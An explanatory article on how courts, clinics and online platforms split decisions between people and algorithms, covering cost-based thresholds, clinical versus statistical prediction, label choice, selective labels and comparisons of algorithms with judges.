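# How courts, medicine and online platforms divide decisions between people and algorithms

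## What does it mean to divide a decision between a person and an algorithm?

Courts, hospitals, welfare agencies and large online platforms now make many of their decisions partly by algorithm. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may have a computed risk score. A radiologist may read an X-ray that software has already marked, and a social network may delete a post before any employee has looked at it. An algorithm here is a computational procedure whose output (a score, a category or a piece of text) someone uses in a decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, gives two simple cases. A spam filter removes messages with nobody involved, while a bank employee reads a credit assessment and then decides about the loan. Most of the arrangements that people argue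 about are harder to classify than these two, and the usual terms for them are imprecise.

### The parts of one decision

After a woman has a routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, somebody has to decide whether to recall her for further tests. Those tests may end in a biopsy, the removal of a little tissue for examination.

The clinic gathers facts by taking images of a woman and looking up her earlier ones. A person or a program predicts how likely she is to have cancer. Someone also weighs the possible errors by settling how much worse it would be to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. This usually happens long before the patient arrives, and often nobody puts it in those terms. The next step is to decide whether to recall her, and she then gets the reasons in a letter or a conversation. Finally, a second reader, an audit or a complaint may lead to a review.

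Nothing forces one party to do all of this. Software can predict while a doctor decides, or a doctor can decide while software reviews.

### Where the prediction comes from

Some algorithms are fixed rules that experts wrote down. In the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, specialists had to supply all the knowledge, which was slow and expensive. Machine learning instead fits a procedure to past examples. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that to build a spam filter, a company gives a computer e-mails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and the computer finds which features of a message are associated with each mark. These marks are called labels, which are the recorded outcomes or human verdicts that a model learns to predict. A model for mammograms is trained on old, labeled images and then produces a score for each new image.

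The choice of label strongly affects what a model learns. A label can record that a biopsy confirmed cancer or that a radiologist recalled the patient, but a model trained on recall decisions learns to imitate radiologists, including their mistakes. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a program that a British medical school built in the 1980s to sort applicants, using its own past admission files. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's selectors apparently had before.

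A language model also learns from examples, but from vast amounts of text, and it works by predicting the most probable next word (Doshi and Moore, 2025, *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*). Such models have reached the courts. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which replaced a version only six months old, includes examples of possible uses and risks of generative AI. Using a language model affects how a decision can be divided. A trained predictor gives a number for one defined outcome, which people can check against what happened. A language model asked about a recall may give a recommendation with reasons that mix the prediction with the weighing of errors, and its answer may vary from one run to the next. People can ask it for a probability instead, but somebody still has to test those probabilities against real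 cases.

### The threshold, and who sets it

A score affects a woman's care only once somebody has picked a threshold, the score above which the clinic recalls her. Two figures describe how a threshold performs. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer who are recalled, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who are not.

In an illustrative group of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer. A threshold that recalls 9 of those 10, and 99 of the other 990, has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Even so, 99 of the 108 women recalled, or eleven in twelve, do not have cancer. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Improving sensitivity and specificity at the same time requires a better model or better images.

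So where should the threshold go? Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the rule, and Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive it step by step. Let p be the probability that this woman has cancer. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, each counted as the extra harm compared with the right decision for the same woman. Recalling her is a mistake only if she is healthy, so the expected cost of a recall is (1 − p) × C_FP. Sending her home is a mistake only if she has cancer, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Recall is the better choice when

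(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

and collecting the terms in p turns this into

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold for recalling a woman is a 1 in 51 chance of cancer, or about 2%. Of 51 women whose risk is exactly at that threshold, 50 will on average be healthy, but the rule is still to recall them all. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

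The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two costs. Equal costs give a threshold of 50%, a ratio of 4 to 1 gives 20%, 9 to 1 gives 10% and 19 to 1 gives 5%. Ling and Sheng note that 50% is also the default in traditional classification methods. A clinic that installed software with this default and never discussed the ratio would therefore be treating the two costs as equal, which would be very odd for cancer.

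The rule requires p to be a real probability: among women with a p of 2%, about two in a hundred should turn out to have the disease. Many models produce scores that rank cases well but are poor as probabilities. For these models, Ling and Sheng describe a method that searches past cases for the cut-off with the lowest cost. Developers also often train models on a set with a much higher share of cancers than a screening clinic sees, which makes the probabilities too high for the clinic. Elkan proves a formula that corrects for this, provided that nothing else about the cases has changed. With this formula, a probability of 90% from a model trained on equal numbers of cancers and healthy scans becomes about 8% where one woman in a hundred has cancer.

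Software can do much of this technical work, but no number of images will show how bad a needless biopsy is compared with a late diagnosis. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) calls this ratio an exchange rate and suggests asking doctors how many patients they would send for biopsy, at most, to find one cancer. A doctor who answers ten accepts nine needless biopsies per cancer, which sets the threshold for biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer.

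Their worked example, on prostate cancer, shows that the better policy can depend on the exchange rate. Of 100 men with a suspicious blood test, 25 have a high-grade tumour. Compared with biopsying all of them, using a new marker to decide whom to biopsy would cut needless biopsies from 75 to 50 but find only 22 of the 25 tumours. They score each policy by taking the percentage of men correctly biopsied and subtracting the percentage needlessly biopsied times the exchange rate. At 9 to 1, which makes the multiplier one-ninth, biopsying everyone scores slightly higher, at 16.7% against 16.4%. At 4 to 1, the marker scores higher, at 9.5% against 6.25%. The marker's sensitivity (88%) and specificity (33%) are the same in both cases, so whether a clinic should use it depends on what the people concerned care about. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, a later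 paper by the same three authors, proposes labelling the threshold axis of such charts "preference".

These preferences can differ widely. *Circulating Thioredoxin 1 as an Adjunct to Mammography for Breast Cancer Detection* treats anything from 1% to 30% as a clinically relevant threshold for further tests. Under the rule, a 1% threshold means that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 30% threshold means that it is a little over twice as bad. Facts can narrow the range. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a urologist rules out biopsy below a 5% risk of high-grade cancer, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. But the urologist settles on 10% and expects some colleagues to act at 6% or 7%, and no further data would show that the urologist or those colleagues are mistaken.

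A machine can make the prediction, but somebody has to judge how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and could be asked to defend that judgement. Values also affect the prediction itself, through the choice of which outcome to predict (the label). Vickers and colleagues count only high-grade tumours, because low-grade ones do not need treatment. An employer who wants software to find "good" applicants has to decide whether "good" means selling the most or never being late.

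### Five questions

Besides who supplies which part of a decision, the division depends mostly on who acts first, who sees the other's assessment, who has the last word, which cases get a second look, and who is responsible for the result.

The order in which a person and an algorithm give their answers can change the outcome, even when the people and the software stay the same. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with participants who read clinical images with AI support. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it.

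*Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes a more radical design that hides the advice altogether. A person and an AI system judge each case independently. If they agree, their decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. *Beyond AI advice* argues that in the usual arrangement, a person who sees the advice first must tell good advice from bad, and may lose the skill to do so over time.

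In most research, the human makes the final decision. The table of experiments in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) shows this across tasks as different as spotting deepfakes and searching for hostages by drone. One reason, raised by the fifth question, is that the law can hold a doctor or a judge to account but not a program. But the person who makes the final decision may have had little say in how the system works. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring a human in the process let vendors and agencies shift the blame for an algorithm's errors onto low-level staff. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that every system is in use because an organisation chose to use it.

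These questions distinguish four arrangements that often go under the same name. An adviser gives a recommendation before another party decides. A checker reviews a decision that another party has already made or drafted. In triage, an algorithm sorts the cases, so that some get less human attention or none. Under full automation, no person takes part in the individual case. Some of the examples below describe existing practice, and others describe only a possible design.

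| | Court | Clinic | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A judge reads a risk score, then rules on release before trial | A radiologist sees the software's marks on a mammogram, then decides on recall | A moderator sees a score for likely hate speech, then keeps or removes the post |
| Checker | Software compares a draft sentence with those in similar cases and alerts the judge to a large gap | Software rereads mammograms that a radiologist has passed as clear and sends back the suspicious ones | Staff re-examine an automated removal after the user complains |
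| Triage | Software sends undisputed money claims to a clerk and contested ones to a judge | Low-scoring mammograms get one human reader and the others get two | Posts with middling scores go to a moderator, and no one looks at the rest |
| Full automation | Software enters judgment when a defendant misses the deadline to reply | Software clears a mammogram and sends the letter, with no human reader | A filter deletes spam as it arrives |

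The adviser and checker roles differ on the first two questions. When the machine advises, the person sees its output before forming a view, and the danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. When the machine checks, the person has already taken a position, and the danger is more that they dismiss the alert. For triage, the fourth question matters most. A radiologist may make the final decision on every image she reads, but she cannot detect a cancer in an image that never reaches her, which is one reason trials of this kind of split in mammography have drawn so much interest. Under full automation, only the organisation is left to answer for the result.

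A person or an algorithm can fill either role. In the table's examples of a checker, a machine checks a person in the court and the clinic, while people check a machine on the platform. For the last of these, the EU's Digital Services Act allows an automated first decision on a post but brings in "appropriately qualified staff" afterwards (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Real systems also combine the four arrangements. A platform might delete the highest-scoring posts automatically, queue the doubtful ones for moderators, show those moderators the score, and have other staff handle complaints. The question of whether such a platform's moderation "is automated" needs a separate answer for each step.

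### In the loop, on the loop, and the ladder of automation

Policy documents often describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop". In Doshi and Moore's usage, a person is in the loop if the machine's decision needs their approval, and on the loop if they can veto it. The two arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose software drafts the letters sent to women after screening. If a radiologist is in the loop, each letter waits until she signs it. If she is on the loop, it goes out that evening unless she stops it, even if she was too busy to read it.

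Many writers use "human in the loop" less strictly. Green uses it for human oversight in general, including a judge who merely receives a risk score, and Verfassungsblog also uses it for staff who review a platform's decision afterwards. A reader can therefore learn little from the phrase alone about what the person can do. Whether a decision legally counts as solely automated is a separate test.

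Both phrases belong to an older way of thinking, which places every arrangement on a single scale, from a person doing everything to a machine acting without human involvement. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, improved on this by using a separate scale for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A screening clinic might then score high on analysis, where software reads the image, low on selection, where a radiologist decides, and high again on carrying out, if software sends the letters automatically. In their model, the consequences of errors are one of the criteria by which a designer chooses the levels, but weighing them is not one of the four functions.

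Even four separate scales of automation measure only how much of the work has passed from person to machine, so they don't capture work that the machine adds. For example, software can reread the mammograms that a radiologist has passed as clear. She still gathers information, judges and decides as she did before, so the arrangement sits near the bottom of the scales. Yet because of the second check, some women are recalled who would not have been otherwise.

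Doshi and Moore come closer. Their scale has 20 types, ten with a human decision-maker and ten that mirror them with an AI one. It therefore covers a machine that can veto a human decision, or whose approval the decision requires. But the scale ranks authority, and a machine that checks human decisions often has none. For example, it may send an alert that a radiologist is free to ignore. How much good the alert does then depends on when it arrives, whether she must give a reason for dismissing it, and whether anyone else sees that she dismissed it.

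## Which tasks suit machine learning?

Whether an algorithm advises, checks, sorts cases or decides alone, people have to be able to rely on its output, and for some tasks no amount of data makes that possible. A task is promising for machine learning when it meets seven conditions: a prediction settles much of the decision; the label records what people care about; past cases are many and resemble future ones; the available inputs predict the outcome; feedback arrives, and the decision does not distort it; people can find and undo errors; and the people concerned agree on the aims. This list draws on a dispute in psychology that began before offices had computers, and on later work by economists and computer scientists.

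### Statistical against clinical prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about whether a trained professional or a formula better predicts how people will behave, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend after parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) sets out the terms of the comparison. The professional and the formula receive the same information, predict one of a few possible outcomes, such as yes or no, and are judged on their average performance. "Clinical" means any informal judgement an expert makes in their head, and "statistical" means a rule based on how often things happened in past cases.

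The earliest study that Meehl found dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess, working with the Illinois parole board, picked 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and earlier employment, and gave each prisoner a point for every factor in his favour. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one offended again. Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess also compared the points with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 86% for the points. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 51% for the points. Neither psychiatrist matched the points on both counts, even though the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" and the points gave a forecast for every man.

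Many such comparisons followed. Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Recht's breakdown of their 136 comparisons puts the formula ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46%, the two within about five points of each other in 48%, and the expert clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. A second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, favoured the formula in 52% of 48 comparisons and the expert in 10%. Experts rarely win, but where the two are about equally accurate, as in close to half of Grove's comparisons, the argument for a formula has to be that it is cheaper or more consistent.

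Why do experts win so rarely? Recht's answer is that the terms of the contest nearly guarantee it. Take 100 prisoners with identical files, 30 of whom will offend again. A common way to mark a forecast p is the Brier score, the squared gap between p and what happened (1 for a new offence, 0 for none), so that lower is better. The average over the group is

0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p² = p² − 0.6p + 0.3,

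which is lowest at p = 0.3. With any other rate in place of 30%, the best forecast is again that rate. Giving all 100 men a 30% risk earns a score of 0.21. An expert who gives half of them 10% and the other half 50%, on a hunch that carries no information, scores 0.25, the same as someone who says 50% every time. Judges may do something similar. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, who studied bail rulings in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, concluded that a key problem is that judges treat noise as if it were signal.

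An expert can still predict better than a formula by knowing something the formula leaves out. Meehl's example is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. The formula still gives a 90% chance that he will go, while anyone who has seen the plaster cast knows he is much less likely to. Meehl accepted this, and replied that one can also record how the expert's exceptions turn out, and ignore them if they are less accurate than the formula. This works where exceptions are frequent enough to count, but a doctor who sees a particular oddity twice in a career has too few cases to judge by.

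Recht stresses that Meehl never wanted to do away with clinicians. Meehl left open-ended questions to them, and someone still had to observe the patient and record what they saw. His result covers multiple-choice questions about data available to both the clinician and the algorithm, and much of what courts and hospitals do does not take that form.

### When a prediction settles the decision

Even a perfect forecast doesn't settle every decision. In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues imagine two people making decisions that involve rain. One is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work and needs to know only how likely rain is. The other faces a drought, is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, and needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. A better weather forecast helps the first person but is nearly useless to the second.

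They put this in a formula. Let X be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of the decision on the payoff is

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X (which depends on Y) + ∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X.

The first term is the direct benefit of acting. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, so estimating this benefit requires a prediction of the outcome Y. The second term is the benefit of changing the outcome, and estimating it requires knowing how the action X affects Y. This term is zero for an umbrella, which does not affect the weather. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so its value depends entirely on the second term. Machine learning, as ordinarily used, predicts Y but provides little information about causes.

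Kleinberg and colleagues use hip and knee replacement as their example. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They studied 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010 and were on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people. They fitted a model to two-thirds of these patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, the death rate was 43.5% according to the paper's table and 56% according to its text. The lower figure fits better with the statement that this group accounts for a tenth of all futile operations.

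"Prediction Policy Problems" treats the choice of whether to replace a patient's hip or knee as a prediction of whether the patient will live long enough to benefit. It leaves out deaths in the first month, because the operation itself might have caused them. It also checks whether the riskiest patients had the most to gain, which could have justified operating anyway, and finds no significant difference between them and other patients in visits for joint pain, physiotherapy or injections before surgery.

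They then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest tenth of patients to other eligible patients of middling risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million, but 38,533 people who would not have died would have to wait, between three and four for each futile operation avoided. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how bad a futile operation is compared with making a patient who would have lived wait.

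Other cases fail the condition outright. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that a court that sets a higher bail because it predicts a new offence may make one more likely. The paper also lists Navigate, which colleges use to predict who will drop out so that they can offer those students help. The college most needs to know whether its help works, but a list of students at risk does not show which of them the help would keep in college, and those with the highest risk scores may be the hardest to keep.

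### What the label records

A model can accurately predict the wrong thing. ImpactPro, a program from the US company Optum, helps decide which patients enter a scheme for people at high medical risk. It is meant to find the patients who most need care, but it was trained to predict what their care costs. Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, which showed that cost is often a poor measure of need because people have unequal access to care. If two patients are equally sick, the one who has trouble getting to a doctor costs less, receives a lower score and may miss the extra help. Testing the predictions against actual costs would not have exposed the fault, because a model that predicted every bill to the dollar would still have given that patient a lower score.

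A variant of the problem arises in child protection, where the Allegheny Family Screening Tool informs decisions about which families to investigate for maltreatment. Since nobody has a record of maltreatment itself, the tool is trained to predict whether a child will enter foster care or be referred several times within two years. Both outcomes depend on what other people do, so a family whose neighbours and teachers are quick to report will tend to score higher than one that nobody watches, whatever happens at home.

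The choice of label can also put some people at a disadvantage. The last section mentioned an employer who defines a good worker as one who is never late. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that poorer employees may live further from work and be delayed more by traffic jams and late trains, so this label would count against them even if they were better at the job.

Skin cancer diagnosis suits machine learning well because biopsies provide reliable labels. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017) report in *What can machine learning do?* that programs trained on images with later biopsy results diagnosed skin cancer more accurately than doctors. A program trained on doctors' opinions could at best pool the skill of many doctors. They warn that such reliable labels are hard to obtain for psychiatric diagnosis, hiring and legal cases, which include much of what public bodies would like to automate. In *A Validity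 Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) suggest turning such doubts into a list of questions for people to answer when deciding whether to build a tool.

### Enough past cases, and a predictable outcome

More examples generally make a model more accurate, but only if the new cases resemble the old ones. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell explain that spam filters succeed because new e-mails arrive faster than spammers change their tricks, so engineers can keep retraining the filters. Few public services have that advantage. Recht notes that technology companies retrain their models constantly, while medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades after they stop working well.

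A large number of cases does not make up for a mismatch between those cases and the ones being decided. The Public Safety Assessment, a score that US courts use before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that in some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those data. Thresholds that suited the original cases then mark far too many people as dangerous, and courts detain people they would otherwise release. Recalibrating the score with local data can correct some of this.

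The outcome must also be predictable from what is known at the time. In 2017 Epic, a large US supplier of hospital software, released a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the tool ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By 2021 hundreds of hospitals had the tool, and a study that year measured an AUC of 0.63. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. Wang and colleagues present this result as a limit to prediction. That may be part of the explanation, but the gap between Epic's figure and the study's could equally come from differences between the hospitals studied and those in the training data.

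Forecasts about people's lives are more limited in accuracy, because much of what matters has not happened yet. Half of the men whom the parole points marked as likely violators did not violate parole. The model for joint patients used 3,305 variables, but according to the table's figure, even the 1% at greatest risk were more likely than not to survive the year. Handing the forecast back to a judge would not remove this limit, because it applies to human forecasters too. Everyone therefore has reason to be wary of taking irreversible steps, such as removing a child, based on a forecast.

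### Feedback, errors and aims

Weather forecasting suits machine learning because the forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and the forecast does not affect the rain. Police predictions, by contrast, can affect the records used to check them. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a neighbourhood with average crime that the police patrol more than others. They record more crime there, a model trained on their records marks the area as risky, and the extra patrols that follow produce still more records, which make the model appear correct. Courts have a different problem because nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial.

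Brynjolfsson and Mitchell include tolerance for error among their criteria for suitable tasks, because almost every machine-learning system works with probabilities and will sometimes be wrong. How much error people can tolerate depends on its consequences. Someone who finds a friend's e-mail in the spam folder can move it back. In 2013 the Netherlands began using an algorithm to detect welfare fraud. According to Wang and colleagues, officials wrongly accused 30,000 parents, some of whose debts reached hundreds of thousands of euros. Many accusations came from incorrect data, but the parents had no effective way to challenge them, and the government eventually resigned. An appeal process would have caught some of these errors, but staff would have had to read the appeals, reducing the savings that usually justify such a system.

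Finally, a model needs a way to score decisions. Once people choose one, the best decision in each case follows mechanically, which Recht calls "metrical determinism". This is convenient when everyone accepts the score. One proposal would allocate donor kidneys by how long each patient would live after the transplant. Wang and colleagues object that this would give patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have a better chance of a transplant. Few patients seem likely to act on that. A more serious problem is that people who think kidneys should go to whoever has waited longest would reject the proposal even if its forecasts were perfect.

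### Are such systems illegitimate by default?

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 such systems in a search of 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight influential ones for seven flaws. One of the eight was COMPAS, a risk score used in US criminal courts. Four of the flaws are failures to meet conditions described above: predictions that do not lead to good decisions, labels that do not match the goal, data from a different setting, and outcomes that are hard to predict. The other three are unequal performance across groups, the lack of a way to contest decisions, and incentives to game the score. They found these flaws widespread and hard to fix by engineering, so they consider any such system illegitimate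 unless its developer shows how it avoids them.

The survey is better evidence for a weaker claim than for this one. It examined eight systems chosen for their impact, so its results may not hold for the other 39. The evidence that a particular system has a particular flaw is sometimes only partial or circumstantial, often because developers disclose little. Several of the flaws would also affect any decision about an uncertain future, including one that a person makes alone.

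Recht quotes Wang and colleagues' complaint that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem does not help anyone discover better interventions. He contrasts their view with that of Burgess, who wanted a more liberal parole system and hoped that his point system would be fairer and less political than officials' discretion. Both sides may be right, because a formula can forecast better than a parole board and still distract people from asking what would help prisoners stay out of trouble.

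Economists have reported much more favourable results. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education by dividing the benefit to the public by the net cost to the government. The ratio was infinite in each domain, which means that the algorithm produced benefits and paid for itself. The bail study reports that an algorithm could reduce every category of crime while lowering the share of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail, though this depends on how one estimates what detained defendants would have done if released.

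The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. According to the bail study, the gains depend on a clear link between prediction and decision, a full account of what counts as a payoff, and sound estimates of what would have happened otherwise. A developer who met those conditions would have dealt with several of Wang and colleagues' objections. Ludwig and colleagues ask for more development and careful evaluation, and do not recommend a general roll-out. The remaining dispute is mostly about the default. Wang and colleagues want proof before use, which makes sense where a system could ruin people without anyone noticing. But where the existing human process is already doing harm, that harm continues during the wait for proof, and a rule that assesses only the algorithm does not count it.

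### What language models change

Meehl's contest required data that a machine could read, and very little existed in 1954. Recht observes that language models can now process detailed patient records, and that the range of machine-readable material keeps growing.

Language models also remove the need for labelled examples in many tasks. A model can take a written rule, such as a platform's definition of hate speech or the conditions for a housing grant, and judge whether a post or letter meets it. Programmers tried to automate written rules long ago with expert systems. These were limited partly because, as Zuiderveen Borgesius explains, logical rules fit badly with a world in which many things are true only by degrees. Language models can cope with vague terms and odd phrasing. They also weaken one of Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's criteria, that a task should not need long chains of reasoning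 or wide background knowledge. The article tied that criterion to the methods of 2017.

Correctness is harder to measure when a model makes a judgment than when it predicts an event. A court can check which released defendants failed to appear, but no later event shows whether a post was hateful. A platform can only compare the model's verdict with human verdicts, which gives no firm answer when competent people disagree. The model can give reasons, but these can be plausible even when the verdict is wrong.

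*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) used language models to assess work in the UK civil service. One model extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 job adverts. Eight models then applied a written scale to the text, rating each task from 0 to 1 for the share of its content that current AI systems could perform. The average task scored 0.39, and the average role scored 0.363 when the adverts were weighted to match the actual workforce. About 65% of the variation lay between tasks within the same role, while profession and grade together explained only 4%. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether AI can do a civil servant's job, or a lawyer's. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had made the same point with a 21-question checklist, noting that software could help lawyers sort documents but would struggle to interview witnesses.

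The models ranked tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.76, but agreed less on how high the scores should be. On some clerical tasks, disproportionately from the courts service, roughly half of the models gave scores near zero and the others gave high ones, depending on whether they treated the task as needing a human or physical presence. In a test with one model, deleting the numerical bands from the instructions lowered scores by 13% on average. Older versions of two models also gave scores about 0.1 lower than their successors.

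Ledingham and colleagues also asked 15 specialists in AI tools for the civil service to rate 71 of the tasks. The eight models' average ratings correlated at 0.89 with the specialists' average ratings, but the specialists agreed poorly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). The models had therefore matched the average of rather different opinions, which may be good enough for ranking millions of tasks but would be a weak basis for refusing somebody a grant.

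The score also estimates only what AI systems could technically do, which is narrower than suitability. Ledingham and colleagues say that legal duties and accountability are barriers to actual use. Assessing grant applications, for example, could score highly even though nobody has a record of which past applicants deserved the money. In a further exercise, a language model redesigned 10,000 of the roles and replaced 12% of the original tasks. Two-thirds of the replacements explicitly involved reviewing or checking AI output, which relies on people being good at checking.

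### Four tasks compared

The table applies the seven conditions to four tasks. Its entries are judgements, and a particular clinic, court or platform might rate better or worse. Custody here means a dispute between two parents. "Prediction" includes estimating a present fact that nobody yet knows, such as whether a shadow on an X-ray is cancer.

| | Reading a mammogram | Predicting failure to appear in court | Removing a post as hate speech | Deciding child custody |
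|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction settles much of the decision | Largely, once the clinic has set a threshold | Partly: a reminder might work better than detention | Partly: applying the rule settles it, but that takes judgement | No: the child's future depends on what the court orders |
| The label records what people care about | Mostly: biopsies and later diagnoses record cancer, including some that would never do harm | Partly: the file shows an absence, whether the person fled or forgot | Weakly: the label is a reviewer's opinion | No: past rulings record what judges chose, not how children fared |
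| Past cases are many and resemble future ones | Yes, until the equipment or the patients change | Many, but courts and populations differ | Many, but slang and targets change fast | Fewer, and families differ in ways that files omit |
| The inputs predict the outcome | Fairly well, though some cancers do not show | Modestly: much depends on later events | Often, unless the meaning depends on context outside the post | Poorly, over a whole childhood |
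| Feedback arrives undistorted | Quickly after a recall, slowly after an all-clear | Within months, but only for people whom the judge released | Mainly when someone appeals or complains | After years, and only for the home the court chose |
| People can find and undo errors | False alarms yes; a missed cancer may surface too late | A needless detention stays hidden, and nobody can give back the time | Staff can restore a post, though its moment may have passed | Hard to find; a later order cannot return lost years |
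| The people concerned agree on the aims | Broadly, but they weigh misses and false alarms differently | On attendance yes; on how much liberty to give up for it, no | No: they disagree about where offence ends and hate begins | On the child's welfare in name; rarely on what it requires |

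## How can an algorithm be compared fairly with a judge or a doctor?

In bail decisions, nobody can directly count whether a risk score or a judge is right more often, because when a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have come back for trial. A similar problem arises when a doctor sends a patient home without a test, since nobody learns what the test would have shown. Any claim that an algorithm does better than judges or doctors therefore depends on how the researchers dealt with the missing outcomes.

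### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Fifty of them have relatives in the courtroom, which the file does not mention, and 10% of these fifty would miss their trial if released. Half of the other fifty would miss theirs. A judge who notices the relatives releases the first fifty and jails the rest. A model trained on the released defendants, 5 of whom missed their trial, gives all 100 a risk of 10%. The model looks perfectly accurate if researchers check it against the people the judge released. But if a court relied on it and released everyone, 30 defendants would miss their trial instead of the predicted 10.

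In the selective labels problem, outcomes are available only for cases that a person decided one way, and that person may have chosen those cases for reasons missing from the data. Collecting more cases from the same judge would not solve the problem.

The error can be large. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained a model on patients the doctors had tested and applied it to high-risk patients the doctors had not tested. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that testing these patients would produce 2,738 positive results, about ten times the 266 that the doctors' own tests had found in the same set of visits. For some patients, the researchers also had the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity that doctors see but research data usually lack.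 Adding it to the model lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients, including all the untested patients at highest risk. The doctors had information that the model lacked, and they often used it well.

A judge decides whether to release a defendant without stating the probability that the defendant will return to court, and her decision depends on how much risk she accepts as well as on her forecast. A judge who releases nearly everyone will have more defendants fail to return than a stricter colleague, even if she is better at predicting who will. A fair comparison between a judge and an algorithm therefore has to hold the release rate fixed.

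### Strict judges and lenient judges

Researchers can get around both difficulties by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. If a court assigns cases at random, both kinds of judge receive similar defendants, so the lenient judges' records show what happened when defendants like those the strict judges jailed were released.

In a hypothetical court, two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 135 reoffend or abscond. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 do. Researchers then use an algorithm that was not trained on these cases to rank the lenient judge's 900 by risk, and suppose that the court had also detained the 100 ranked riskiest. According to the records, 50 of those 100 reoffended or absconded.

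| | Released | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 | 15% |
| Strict judge | 800 | 112 | 14% |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm detains 100 more | 800 | 85 | 10.6% |

At the strict judge's release rate, the algorithm has 85 failures instead of her 112. This count needs no guesswork, because the lenient judge released everyone the algorithm detains. Jailing 100 of the 900 at random would have prevented about 15 failures. The strict judge has 23 fewer failures than the lenient judge, so she does better than chance, but the algorithm has 50 fewer.

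With this method, researchers can simulate jailing more of the people a lenient judge released, but they cannot release the 100 people he jailed and see what happens. The method therefore gives no direct evidence on whether an algorithm could safely release more people than the most lenient judges already do.

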